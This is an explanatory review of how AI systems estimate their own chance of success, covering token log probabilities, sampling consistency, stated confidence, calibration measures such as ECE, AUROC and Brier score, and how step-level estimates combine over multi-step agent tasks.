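# Costs and limits of self-estimation in AI systems: token-level uncertainty, log probabilities and the need to run the system for each instance

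## What self-estimation is and the two objections to it

Self-estimation means using an AI system to estimate whether it will itself succeed at a task. People most want this estimate when they are deciding whether to give the system the task. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a self-driving car about to leave for the mountains in rain and fog. The passengers want to know beforehand whether it will get them there safely, but they don't need a forecast of every turn and braking point. Someone considering giving a software bug to a coding agent (a language model that works through a task in steps and can run programs along the way) has the same question, with less at stake. A failed attempt wastes computing time and hours of someone's work, and a wrong repair that looks right may do much more harm.

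One experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) presented this decision to language models as a series of contracts, each for one programming task. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and solved the task, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and neither earned nor lost anything if it declined. If the probability of success is p, accepting earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. Accepting is therefore profitable on average whenever p is above one half, so the decision requires an estimate of p.

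A language model seems to have a built-in p, since it computes a probability for every piece of text it writes. Zhou and colleagues advise against relying on it, and two of their reasons concern how such estimates are produced. The first is that the estimates apply to single words or single actions, so they cannot reliably predict success at a whole task before it starts. The second is that obtaining them requires running the system on every case. Whether these objections hold depends on what the probabilities are, when they become available, and what would count as a good estimate.

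### Tokens and log probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on training models to state their confidence, describes how a model continues a text by computing a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and turning the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the prompt is "In which year did people first land on the Moon?" and only "In", "The" and "1969" have any real chance of being the first token of the answer. Scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 become probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The software around the model picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

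The spread of such a distribution is a measure of uncertainty. It is usually calculated as entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible tokens. Here the entropy is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens; it would be zero if one token had all the probability. "Token-level uncertainty" means entropy or any other measure computed from the next-token probabilities.

The log probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. It is zero for a certainty and falls further below zero the less likely the token was. For a text y of T tokens, written in reply to a prompt x, the log probabilities add up:

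log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose the reply is "In 1969." and its three tokens, "In", "1969" and the full stop, have probabilities 0.50, 0.90 and 0.80. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −0.11 and −0.22, which sum to −1.02. Raising e to that power gives 0.36, the product of the three probabilities.

Each further token can only lower the product, so long texts get tiny probabilities however good they are. Researchers therefore often divide the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens before converting it back, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.71 in the example. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this score and the plain average, 0.73 here, as the common ways to give a whole text one confidence figure. The same three-token reply therefore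 scores 0.36, 0.71 or 0.73, depending on the method. None of these is obviously the chance that the reply is correct, since they fall short of 1 mostly because of the opening word, where "The" would have served just as well.

Each term in the formula after the first depends on the tokens before it, so a model must generate a reply before it can compute the reply's log probability. Once a text is finished, the model can score it in a single pass, even if somebody else wrote it.

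### Three kinds of self-estimate

Token probabilities are only one way to get an estimate from a system. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the methods into three families, based on probabilities, consistency and verbal statements.

Consistency means agreement among repeated samples. A model can pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. One asks it several times and takes the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of six answers out of ten agreeing, for a score of 0.6. Semantic entropy, a refinement, groups the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Measuring consistency requires only the answers, so it can be used when a commercial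 service does not reveal token probabilities. The weakness of this method is that a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

One gets a model's stated confidence by asking for it. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the model the question and its own answer, and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. One can also ask for a probability before the model answers.

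On the Moon question, the three figures could easily differ. The exact wording has a probability of 0.36, all ten samples might name 1969, for an agreement of 1.0, and the model might write "95%" when asked for its confidence. The model writes that last figure in tokens, which have probabilities of their own. *ConfTuner* works with the probabilities of the possible number tokens, from 0 to 100. The token "80" might have a probability of 0.4 rather than 0.8, with the rest spread over "75", "85" and "90". A statement of confidence about a whole task can thus have its own token-level uncertainty, which is separate from the confidence it expresses.

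### Before a run and after it

A run is one complete attempt by the system at one instance of a task, including all its steps and tool calls. Zhou and colleagues call a predictor anticipative if it works before the run, and reactive if it works after the run but before anyone uses the output. In their notation, an anticipative predictor estimates p(V | i, s, u), where V is the outcome that matters (success or safety), i the instance, s the system and u the user. A reactive predictor can also use the output o, so it estimates p(V | i, o, s, u). By this definition, the log probability of an answer is reactive because it scores the answer.

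Agreement among samples fits the scheme less well. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a question, before any particular line of reasoning, from uncertainty about an answer given the reasoning that led to it. Agreement measures uncertainty about the question. In that sense it is an estimate about the instance rather than any one output, but computing it takes several runs.

An estimate made after seeing the output can be worse than one made beforehand, even though the estimator has more information and Zhou and colleagues say that deciding at that stage is easier. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a coding task for which an agent, asked beforehand, put the chance of success at 45% because the repair required an exact setting from the Chromium browser that it might not know. An agent asked afterwards, with the finished repair in view, put the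 chance at 82%, but the repair was wrong. The paper presents this single case only as an illustration, but it is believable that plausible-looking work can reassure an agent when the task description alone would not.

The computation an estimate needs also depends on the stage of the run at which it is made. A language model first processes the prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill. This pass produces a probability distribution for the first token of the reply, and a set of internal activations on which researchers can train a small classifier, or probe. The model then generates its reply one token at a time, which is called decoding. A prompt of 2,000 tokens and a reply of 500 require one large pass and about 500 small ones, each of which can start only after the previous one finishes. An agent repeats this cycle many times, with tool calls in between.

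Stating a confidence before the run therefore requires prefill and decoding a few tokens. Getting the log probability of the reply requires prefill and decoding the whole reply. Measuring agreement among ten samples requires decoding ten whole replies, although they can share one prefill.

It is hard to separate estimates made before an attempt from those made after it when a model reasons at length before answering, because the model can work out the entire solution in its hidden reasoning and only then state how likely it is to succeed. Barkan and colleagues met this problem in their single-step programming tasks and set these models' reasoning budget to zero so that the estimate would come before the attempt. A before-run estimate from a reasoning model takes little compute only if the model is prevented from attempting the task first.

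### What makes an estimate good

Ten invented instances, each with an outcome of 1 (success) or 0 (failure), are enough to define the usual measures. Predictor A is meant to distinguish likely successes from likely failures, B always gives the overall success rate, and C gives a high estimate for every instance.

| Instance | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
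| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| **ECE** | | 0.08 | 0 | 0.39 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.218 | 0.240 | 0.361 |

Estimates are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the cases given a 70% chance of success do succeed. Predictor A gives 0.9 to four instances, and three of them succeed, so the success rate is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. It gives 0.7 to three instances and 0.3 to another three, with success rates of two thirds and one third, so the gap in each group is about 0.03. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which here is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.03 +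 0.3 × 0.03, or about 0.08.

The measure has known defects. Small samples make good predictors look worse than they are. For example, three instances can only succeed at a rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so no group of three could match an estimate of 0.7 exactly. The result also depends on how the estimates are grouped. The table treats each distinct estimate as a group. With ten bins of equal width, both of C's values would fall into the top bin and its ECE would drop from 0.386 to 0.374. That change is small, but Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that the choice of bins can change which method scores best.

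Predictor B is perfectly calibrated, because its estimate is always 0.6 and six of the ten instances succeed. It is also useless for choosing among them, a point that Lin and colleagues make about any constant predictor that gives the base rate. B lacks discrimination, the ability to rank successes above failures. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher estimate, with a tie counted as half. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Predictor A scores 16.5 out of 24, for an AUROC of 0.69. B gives both instances in every pair the same estimate, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from chance.

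Predictor C has the opposite fault from B. It ranks every success above every failure, but it gives 95% to tasks that always fail. B's fault is more serious. A user of C with some past results could see that 0.99 means success and 0.95 means failure, and relabel the figures accordingly. Relabelling can't help a user of B, because B's output doesn't distinguish successes from failures. Badly calibrated log probabilities may therefore still carry recoverable information.

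The Brier score combines both properties. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, so lower is better. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for how well one can predict a language model's successes, explains that a predictor that always gives the base rate q scores q(1 − q), which for B is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Predictor A's score of 0.218 comes from subtracting 0.032 from the same 0.24 because its groups differ in their success rates, and adding 0.010 because its estimates do not match those rates. Comparing scores across systems can mislead because the score depends on q. For a system that succeeds 95% of the time, a predictor that always gives 0.95 scores 0.0475, even though it cannot tell which instances are more likely to succeed.

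In the contract game, accepting is profitable on average if p exceeds 0.5. An owner using predictor A would therefore accept the first seven instances and earn $3, while an owner using B or C would accept all ten and earn $2. An owner with perfect foresight would earn $6, and C's owner could earn the same by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.97.

### The argument of Zhou and colleagues

Zhou and colleagues consider three possible sources for a prediction of a system's success: people, the system itself, and an external model such as an assessor, which learns from past results. They write that well-calibrated self-estimates can be powerful predictors, although fine-tuning and training on human preferences have been shown to degrade the calibration of language models. They also describe three limits that remain even when calibration is good. A system has access only to its own training data,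 though data from other systems might be informative. The aim of predicting itself well may conflict with the aim of performing well. Finally, self-confidence generally covers only performance, whereas one can build separate predictors for safety or anything else.

The objection about level is a single sentence. For general-purpose systems, it runs, uncertainty estimators work at the level of the token or the specific action and are "incapable of reliably anticipating task success before starting it". Written out in steps, the reasoning appears to be this:

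1. The uncertainty estimates of a general-purpose system concern the next token or the next action.
2. Success concerns the whole task.
3. Before the task starts, estimates about single tokens or actions do not reliably indicate whether the whole task will succeed.
4. So the system's own estimates cannot reliably anticipate success.

The second step is hard to dispute. The first holds for token probabilities but, on its face, not for stated confidence. An agent that says "45%" before it touches the code has made an estimate about the whole task, even though it expresses that estimate in tokens. Developers can also train agents to make such estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has an agent attach a confidence to every action, and defines the target as the probability that the entire attempt will succeed given everything so far. The paper rejects using the probability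 that the current step is correct, because a long task has many valid routes and several actions may be right at once. At the first step, "everything so far" is just the prompt, so the target is the probability of success at the whole task before the agent has acted.

To cover such estimates as well, the objection has to rest on their being unreliable rather than on their level, and only experiments can show whether they are unreliable. The third step also needs testing by experiment, and it is stronger than it needs to be, because "incapable" is a larger claim than "poor at it". Zhou and colleagues cite no study and report no measurement for the sentence on tokens and actions. The earlier version, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has the same paragraph with the objection about cost almost word for word, but lacks that sentence.

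One objection is that "the base system must be run for each instance to obtain the self-estimation", as with log probabilities per token. A footnote adds that reactive predictors in general have the same drawback, because they also need the output. The drawback therefore comes from needing the output rather than from self-estimation itself, and it applies equally to an outside checker that reads the finished answer.

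The strength of the objection depends on what counts as a "run". If a run is a complete attempt, the objection applies to the log probability of an answer and to agreement among samples, but not to a confidence estimate generated before the attempt or to a probe applied to the activations after prefill. If any use of the model on the instance counts as a run, the objection applies to all four methods, but it may then be minor, because prefill and a few tokens can be a small fraction of the compute a long task uses.

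The amount of extra computation also depends on whether the user would have run the system anyway. A user who wants an answer in every case, and only needs to know which answers to check, gets the log probabilities with almost no extra computation. A user who would have turned some tasks away has to run the system on those tasks too. If thirty of a hundred tasks are hopeless, a perfect estimate made after each run requires a hundred runs, thirty of them wasted, while an equally good predictor that works in advance requires seventy runs and a hundred predictions. For some systems, the extra runs are the smaller problem. Somebody can check the score of a chatbot's answer before anyone reads it, but the score for the car's journey into the mountains is complete only when the journey is over, which is too late to protect the passengers.

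## Theory: why the probability of the words is not the probability of success

### The sum behind a prediction of success

If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the probability of success before a run has an exact formula:

P(success | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · c(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, and the sum runs over every output y that the model could write. The factor p(y | x) is the model's probability of writing y, and c(x, y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 if it is not. The log probability of an output gives p(y | x) for that output alone. It does not give the probability of any other output or show whether an output is correct.

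In the Moon example, the reply "In 1969." had a probability of 0.36, but other replies would also have been correct. All replies that begin with "In 1969" together have a probability of 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, since some continue with a comma instead of ending there. Replies that begin with "1969" add 0.20. If nine in ten of the replies that begin with "The" go on to name 1969, they add 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27. The chance of a correct answer is therefore 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.92, compared with 0.36 for the single reply.

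On a second question, the model could have exactly the same probabilities but favour a wrong year. The reply would still have a probability of 0.36, but its chance of success would be at most 0.08. The two questions differ only in c, which the model does not compute. In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) do not treat log probabilities as chances of success, because a model can give a high likelihood to fluent text that is wrong. They average the log probabilities of each agent's output and convert the result with a function fitted to the outcomes of validation runs. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) distinguishes tokens from events. A model outputs a distribution over its vocabulary, whereas "this is valid" is a yes-or-no event, so some calibration step has to connect them. That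 step brings in information about c from outside the model.

The probability of a single reply limits the chance of success. If a reply has probability m, the chance of success is at least m if that reply is correct and at most 1 − m if it is wrong. With m = 0.36, this hardly narrows the range. With m = 0.95, the chance of success is either at least 95% or at most 5%, but m does not show which.

There is still a theoretical case for using a single output. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) starts from proper scoring rules (scores that, like the Brier score, a forecaster optimises by giving honest probabilities) and derives the negative log probability of the most likely output as a measure of uncertainty. The derivation holds only for the most likely output, which takes a lot of computation to find. The usual approximation is to take the most likely token at every step, and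 *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) sets out this shortcut alongside the exact definition. The shortcut can miss the most likely output. If token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while token B has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9, the shortcut finds a reply with probability 0.30 and overlooks one with 0.36. More importantly, the measure describes how concentrated the model's probability is on one output, so a model that puts 0.99 on a wrong reply has almost no uncertainty in this sense.

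The chance of success also depends on how the software picks tokens. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, separate the token-level distributions from the decoding process that turns them into an output. If the software always takes the most likely token, the model answers the Moon question with "In 1969." every time, so its chance of success rises from 0.92 to 1 even though the token probabilities are the same.

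### Length

A reply of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each has a total probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A reply of two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of 0.81. The short reply's total probability is six times higher, but the long reply has the higher geometric mean per token, 0.99 against 0.90. Neither calculation uses any information about which reply is correct.

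Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how many other outputs would also have been correct. Suppose the task is to copy a 200-digit number, with one token for each digit. Any other output is an error, so 0.13 is the chance of a perfect copy. If the task is to write a paragraph on the causes of a war, most of the remaining 0.87 belongs to other paragraphs, many of them just as good. The total probability counts only one correct output, so it leaves out more of the chance of success the more freedom a task allows.

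Averaging per token corrects for length, but the result is no longer a probability. For example, if a reply has two tokens and each has two equally likely options, there are four possible replies with a probability of 0.25 each. The geometric mean gives each reply a score of 0.5, so the scores add up to 2 instead of 1. *MARS* (2024), a paper on weighting tokens by their contribution to meaning, acknowledges that the standard length-normalised score is not a probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) notes that some of its theorems lose their interpretation when the score is not the probability with which the model samples a reply. It still recommends the averaged score for long answers, where the raw probabilities become extremely small, and the raw probability for short ones.

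*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) compared scores with and without averaging on machine translation and speech recognition, and averaging helped to detect errors and unfamiliar inputs in every comparison but one. The exception probably arose because a longer translation has more chances to contain a token that the system fails to copy, and averaging hides that failure. For example, one token with probability 0.01 among 199 tokens at 0.99 lowers the geometric mean only from 0.99 to 0.97, even if that token ruins the text.

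Averaging also introduces a bias in favour of long replies. Tokens near the end of a reply have higher log probabilities than tokens near the beginning, according to *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), so a longer reply gets a higher average. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that, in its own samples, the average log probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth, which multiplies the typical token probability by 1.16. It also found high probabilities at the very start of replies, where models use stock openings such as "To solve this problem". These patterns have little to do with whether the reply solves the problem. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) treats averaging as useful but says it can introduce a new bias, and proposes a correction for length.

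Length can also distort the experiments that test which score works best. Researchers often mark answers automatically, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that some marking methods also depend on length. ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, gives short answers higher marks. Total log probability is also higher for short answers, so the two can be correlated even when neither identifies wrong answers.

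### Wording

Suppose a model has three ways of phrasing one answer, each with a probability of 0.3, and a different answer with a probability of 0.1. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) gives the textbook definition of the uncertainty here, the entropy over all possible outputs. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats, it is

−3 × 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 1.31

The maximum for four outputs is 1.39, so the model looks almost completely uncertain. Adding up the probabilities of phrasings that mean the same thing gives 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of only 0.33, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

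*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) calls token likelihoods a form of lexical confidence and proposes assigning probabilities to meanings instead, which is the idea behind semantic entropy. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gives the same reason for using semantic entropy, noting that a model likely to produce many different texts is not necessarily uncertain if they all mean the same thing.

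The number of ways to phrase an answer can also change which answer looks best. Suppose the right answer has three phrasings, each with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer has one phrasing with probability 0.4. The most likely text is wrong, even though the model has a 0.6 probability of giving the right answer. A method that searches for the most likely output will find the wrong answer and report its probability, 0.4.

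Grouping texts by meaning requires deciding which texts mean the same thing. "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" are the same answer to most questions, but not to a question about how to write an address. Some replies, such as a refusal or a remark about the question, may fit none of the expected meanings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tracks the probability of these replies separately. It also distinguishes the probability of a meaning from a calibrated estimate, which requires a sample of cases with known answers. The distinction is necessary because phrasings can agree and still be wrong. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the three agreeing phrasings may all be false.

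Even grouping equivalent outputs is difficult for agents. Lin and colleagues point out that two sentences are equivalent if they mean the same thing, but that whether two actions are equivalent also depends on their consequences for the task. For example, two programs with almost no lines in common can both pass every test, and changing a single character can make a working program fail.

### Commitment

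A model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to the first token of the right answer and 0.4 to the first token of a wrong one, and the software happens to pick the wrong one. Each of the next 49 tokens only has to fit the text so far, and may well have a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is then 0.972 for the wrong reply. The right reply, with the same 0.99 for its later tokens, would have had 0.980. The geometric means differ by only about 0.008, even though the model was quite uncertain which answer was right.

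Even that difference would be reversed if, at just three of the 49 later places in the right reply, two words fit equally well and each had a probability of 0.5. The right reply's geometric mean would then be 0.941, and it would rank below the wrong reply because more than one word fit in those places.

The training text makes a model unlikely to recover within a sentence. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, observe that documents rarely break off to admit that the writer has no idea, so a model that imitates documents rarely does so either. But they argue that writing one token at a time is not a statistical cause of false statements, because any distribution over documents can be expressed as a series of next-token distributions. They allow that limits on computation might make it a cause in actual models.

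Their point holds for the example. The total probability of the wrong reply is 0.24 and that of the right one is 0.37, which preserves the original ratio of 0.4 to 0.6. The total therefore still reflects the uncertainty at the first token. That uncertainty is lost when one averages over the whole text, or treats the high probabilities of the later tokens as evidence for the answer, when they are evidence only that the text continues as such texts usually do.

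### What training on text calibrates

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model sees a vast amount of text and learns to give a high probability to the token that came next. Its loss is the negative log probability of that token. A base model has had only this training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that base models are typically calibrated for the next token, so about 30% of the tokens to which such a model gives a 30% probability are the ones the writer used.

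A language model's token probabilities forecast what a writer wrote. On a multiple-choice question, this can be very close to forecasting whether the answer is correct, which is what a user cares about. The whole answer is a single letter, so it has only one token and one wording, and no text follows it to inflate the score. For longer text, Kalai and Vempala consider token-level calibration not particularly meaningful. Their example is old models that predicted each word from the two before it. Such models are naturally calibrated for the next word but write mostly gibberish.

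Calibration at the level of facts is a more demanding standard, and Kalai and Vempala proved that a model which meets it must make some facts up. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from a rule. They assume ideal conditions, with n training documents that each contain at most one such fact and no errors. The argument goes as follows:

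1. Count the facts that occur exactly once in the training documents and divide by n. Suppose the result is 20%.
2. About 20% of future documents will then contain a fact that the training documents lacked. This is the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. One can see why it works by taking out one training document at random: its fact is new to the rest exactly when it occurred only once.
3. A calibrated model must therefore give facts outside its training data a total probability of about 20%.
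4. The model cannot tell which of the unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the 20% thus falls on false statements.

With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training documents, the formal bound is

fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

With a million documents, a perfectly calibrated model and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007, so a share of 20% gives a fabrication rate of at least 19%.

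This version of the bound assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally probable given the training data. Without such an assumption, the error term grows with the number of documents, and *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, shows at what corpus size the bound becomes vacuous. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to fabricate facts that appear many times in its training data, or to get arithmetic wrong. They also do not claim that fabrication is inevitable, since later training can reduce it, though this makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

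A model's probabilities can still help predict its errors, although the theorem is sometimes taken to rule this out. The proof covers text written without a prompt, but the same reasoning suggests that a calibrated model asked what a stranger had for lunch would spread its probability over dozens of dishes. The dish it named would probably be wrong, but the probability of that dish, perhaps 3%, would be an accurate forecast of success. It is hard to get that 3% out of a model that computes probabilities for tokens, and to know whether the model is calibrated for meanings at all.

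### When calibration over meanings emerges

There is a theory of when to expect it. Nakkiran and colleagues use what they call a collapsing function, which puts every possible reply into a class such as "Paris" or "Rome". In practice the function is a text-matching rule or a second language model. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all its replies:

π(k | x) = Σ p(y | x), over all replies y in class k

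The class with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and that probability counts as its confidence. The model is calibrated over meanings if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it correctly answers 70% of the questions on which its confidence is 70%.

This provides most of the sum needed to predict success. The probabilities of different wordings of the same answer have been added up, and calibration replaces the missing check c, because nobody has to mark each answer if the confidence matches the success rate over many such questions. However, the guarantee applies to the most common answer, and a single sampled reply is right less often. On questions with exactly 70% confidence, the reply falls in the top class 70% of the time and that class is right 70% of the time, which gives 49%. When the top class is wrong, the correct class has a probability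 of at most 30%, which adds at most 9 percentage points. A single sampled reply is therefore right between 49% and 58% of the time.

Nothing in pretraining asks for this kind of calibration, so the question is why it would appear. The core of the explanation is that miscalibration costs a model something in training. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% on a set of questions and is right on 60% of them. One could lower the probability of every wording of the top answer until they total 60%, and raise everything else in proportion. The average loss would fall by

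0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats per question

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over a set of classes if and only if no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any loss-lowering adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. They have no full proof of this assumption, but it is fairly weak, because the model need not be optimal in any other respect. An earlier theorem supports a milder version of it.

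Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on what information the model has when it starts the reply. A model can only change probabilities token by token. Suppose a reply begins with "In" 60% of the time and "The" 40% of the time, and the top answer follows with a probability of 0.9 after "In" and 0.4 after "The". The total probability of the top answer is then 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. To bring it down to 0.60 with the smallest disturbance, the model must lower "In" to 0.54, raise "The" to 0.46, and make further changes at later tokens. It can work out those figures only if it already has the 0.9 and the 0.4 when it computes the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such intermediate probabilities, a small addition to the model is enough to carry out the adjustment. It is a conjecture that the model can then also learn it.

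The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated over meanings when it can predict its own distribution of answers before it writes the first token. It need not predict which answer is correct. The model should be able to do this for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a hard mathematics problem that it works through step by step, because it usually cannot predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning.

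Experimental results mostly matched the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 replies to each question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were no worse than large ones. When the same models reasoned before answering the mathematics problems, they were poorly calibrated because they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of the 50 replies. Models further trained to follow instructions were also often poorly calibrated, but the theory does not predict good calibration for them.

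They also tested the condition itself, using five sizes of one base model, Qwen2.5, and three styles of answering. For each of the fifteen combinations, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this accurately, the model tended to be well calibrated. The add-on did badly on step-by-step reasoning, and also on the smallest model when that model answered in sentences. The result fits the theory, but fifteen combinations on one set of school mathematics problems are modest support.

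For short questions, this is a serious counterexample to the claim by Zhou and colleagues that token-level estimators cannot reliably anticipate success. A model trained only on tokens can have usable probabilities over whole answers, and in the cases the theory covers, it has the information it needs before it starts to write. On long tasks, the theory supports their claim. The work between the prompt and the result, which makes such tasks worth giving to a model, also prevents the model from forecasting its result.

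The positive finding has limits even for short questions. The theory applies to questions similar to the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where the usual answer in the training text is false. Their measurements also require many replies to each question, and they leave aside the computation this takes. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) still describes the calibration of confidence over meanings as underexplored, because most work on meanings has aimed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

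### From steps to whole tasks

For an agent, write a_t for the action at step t, o_t for what comes back from its tools or environment, and h_t for everything up to that point. The sum over outputs becomes a sum over complete runs τ:

P(success | x) = Σ_τ [ Π_t p(a_t | h_{t−1}) · e(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_t) ] · c(x, τ)

The model computes the factors p but not the factors e, which are the probabilities of the environment's responses and depend on things like whether a website is working. An agent may give the correct command a probability of 0.99 even though the service that the command calls is down one time in ten. Low probabilities can also mislead, because an agent may spread its probability over several actions that would all work. Lin and colleagues raise this possibility about entropy measured over actions.

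One way to avoid the sum is to estimate each step's probability of success and multiply the estimates. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that the product can be wrong even when the estimates are perfectly calibrated. An agent's task has two steps and succeeds only if both do. Both steps depend on the same toss of a fair coin, and the agent gives each a confidence of 1/2. In one version, both steps succeed on heads, so the task succeeds half the time. In another, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, so the task never succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so the confidences are perfectly calibrated, but their product, 1/4, matches neither version's success rate.

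For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact relation is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + covariance

where the covariance is ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)) and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With both rates at 1/2, the covariance is +1/4 when the steps always agree and −1/4 when they never do. Estimates for single steps don't contain it.

The range of possible answers widens with the number of steps. Take a task of 20 steps, each of which succeeds in 95% of runs:

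| How the failures occur | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No two steps ever fail in the same run | 0 |
| Steps fail independently | 0.36 |
| A shared cause ruins every step in 3% of runs; other failures are independent | 0.64 |
| All failures have one shared cause | 0.95 |

A shared cause of failure might be a misread instruction or a missing password. In the top row, each of the 20 steps fails in a different 5% of runs, so every run fails. A user who knows only that each step is 95% reliable can't rule out any probability of overall success from 0 to 0.95.

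The probability that every step succeeds is always the probability that step one succeeds, times the probability that step two succeeds given that step one did, and so on. In the bottom row, these factors are 0.95 followed by nineteen ones. The log probability of a text applies the same chain rule just as exactly, but its factors are the probabilities that the model writes each token given the previous ones. Calculating the chance of success requires the probability that each step works given that the previous ones have worked.

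Lin and colleagues also calculate how far the ordinary success rate p_k of a step can lie from the conditional rate q_k that belongs in the product:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

R_{k−1} is the chance that all earlier steps succeed, and ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and success at all the earlier ones. When p_k is 0.95 and ρ_k is 0.1, the gap is a negligible 0.007 if the earlier steps all succeed in 90% of runs, but 0.027 if they all succeed in only 40%, and such gaps build up over the steps. Adding their sizes gives an upper bound on the total error, but a weak one for long tasks. In a typical 20-step case, the bound exceeds 1, and so excludes nothing, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

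Under the formula, positive correlations make the product of the success rates too low. Lin and colleagues also found positive correlations in agents' real runs. If an agent's multiplied confidences are far too high, errors occurring together cannot explain it, and the step confidences themselves are the more likely cause.

### Repairing a failed step

All of this assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but many agents can notice an error and try again. If the 20 steps fail independently, the agent notices every failure, and a second try also works 95% of the time, each step's probability of success rises to 0.9975 and the whole task's rises from 0.36 to 0.95. If the agent notices only 80% of its failures, the task's probability of success is 0.79. The product of the first-try success rates is 0.36 in all three cases, so it doesn't reflect the agent's ability to recover from errors.

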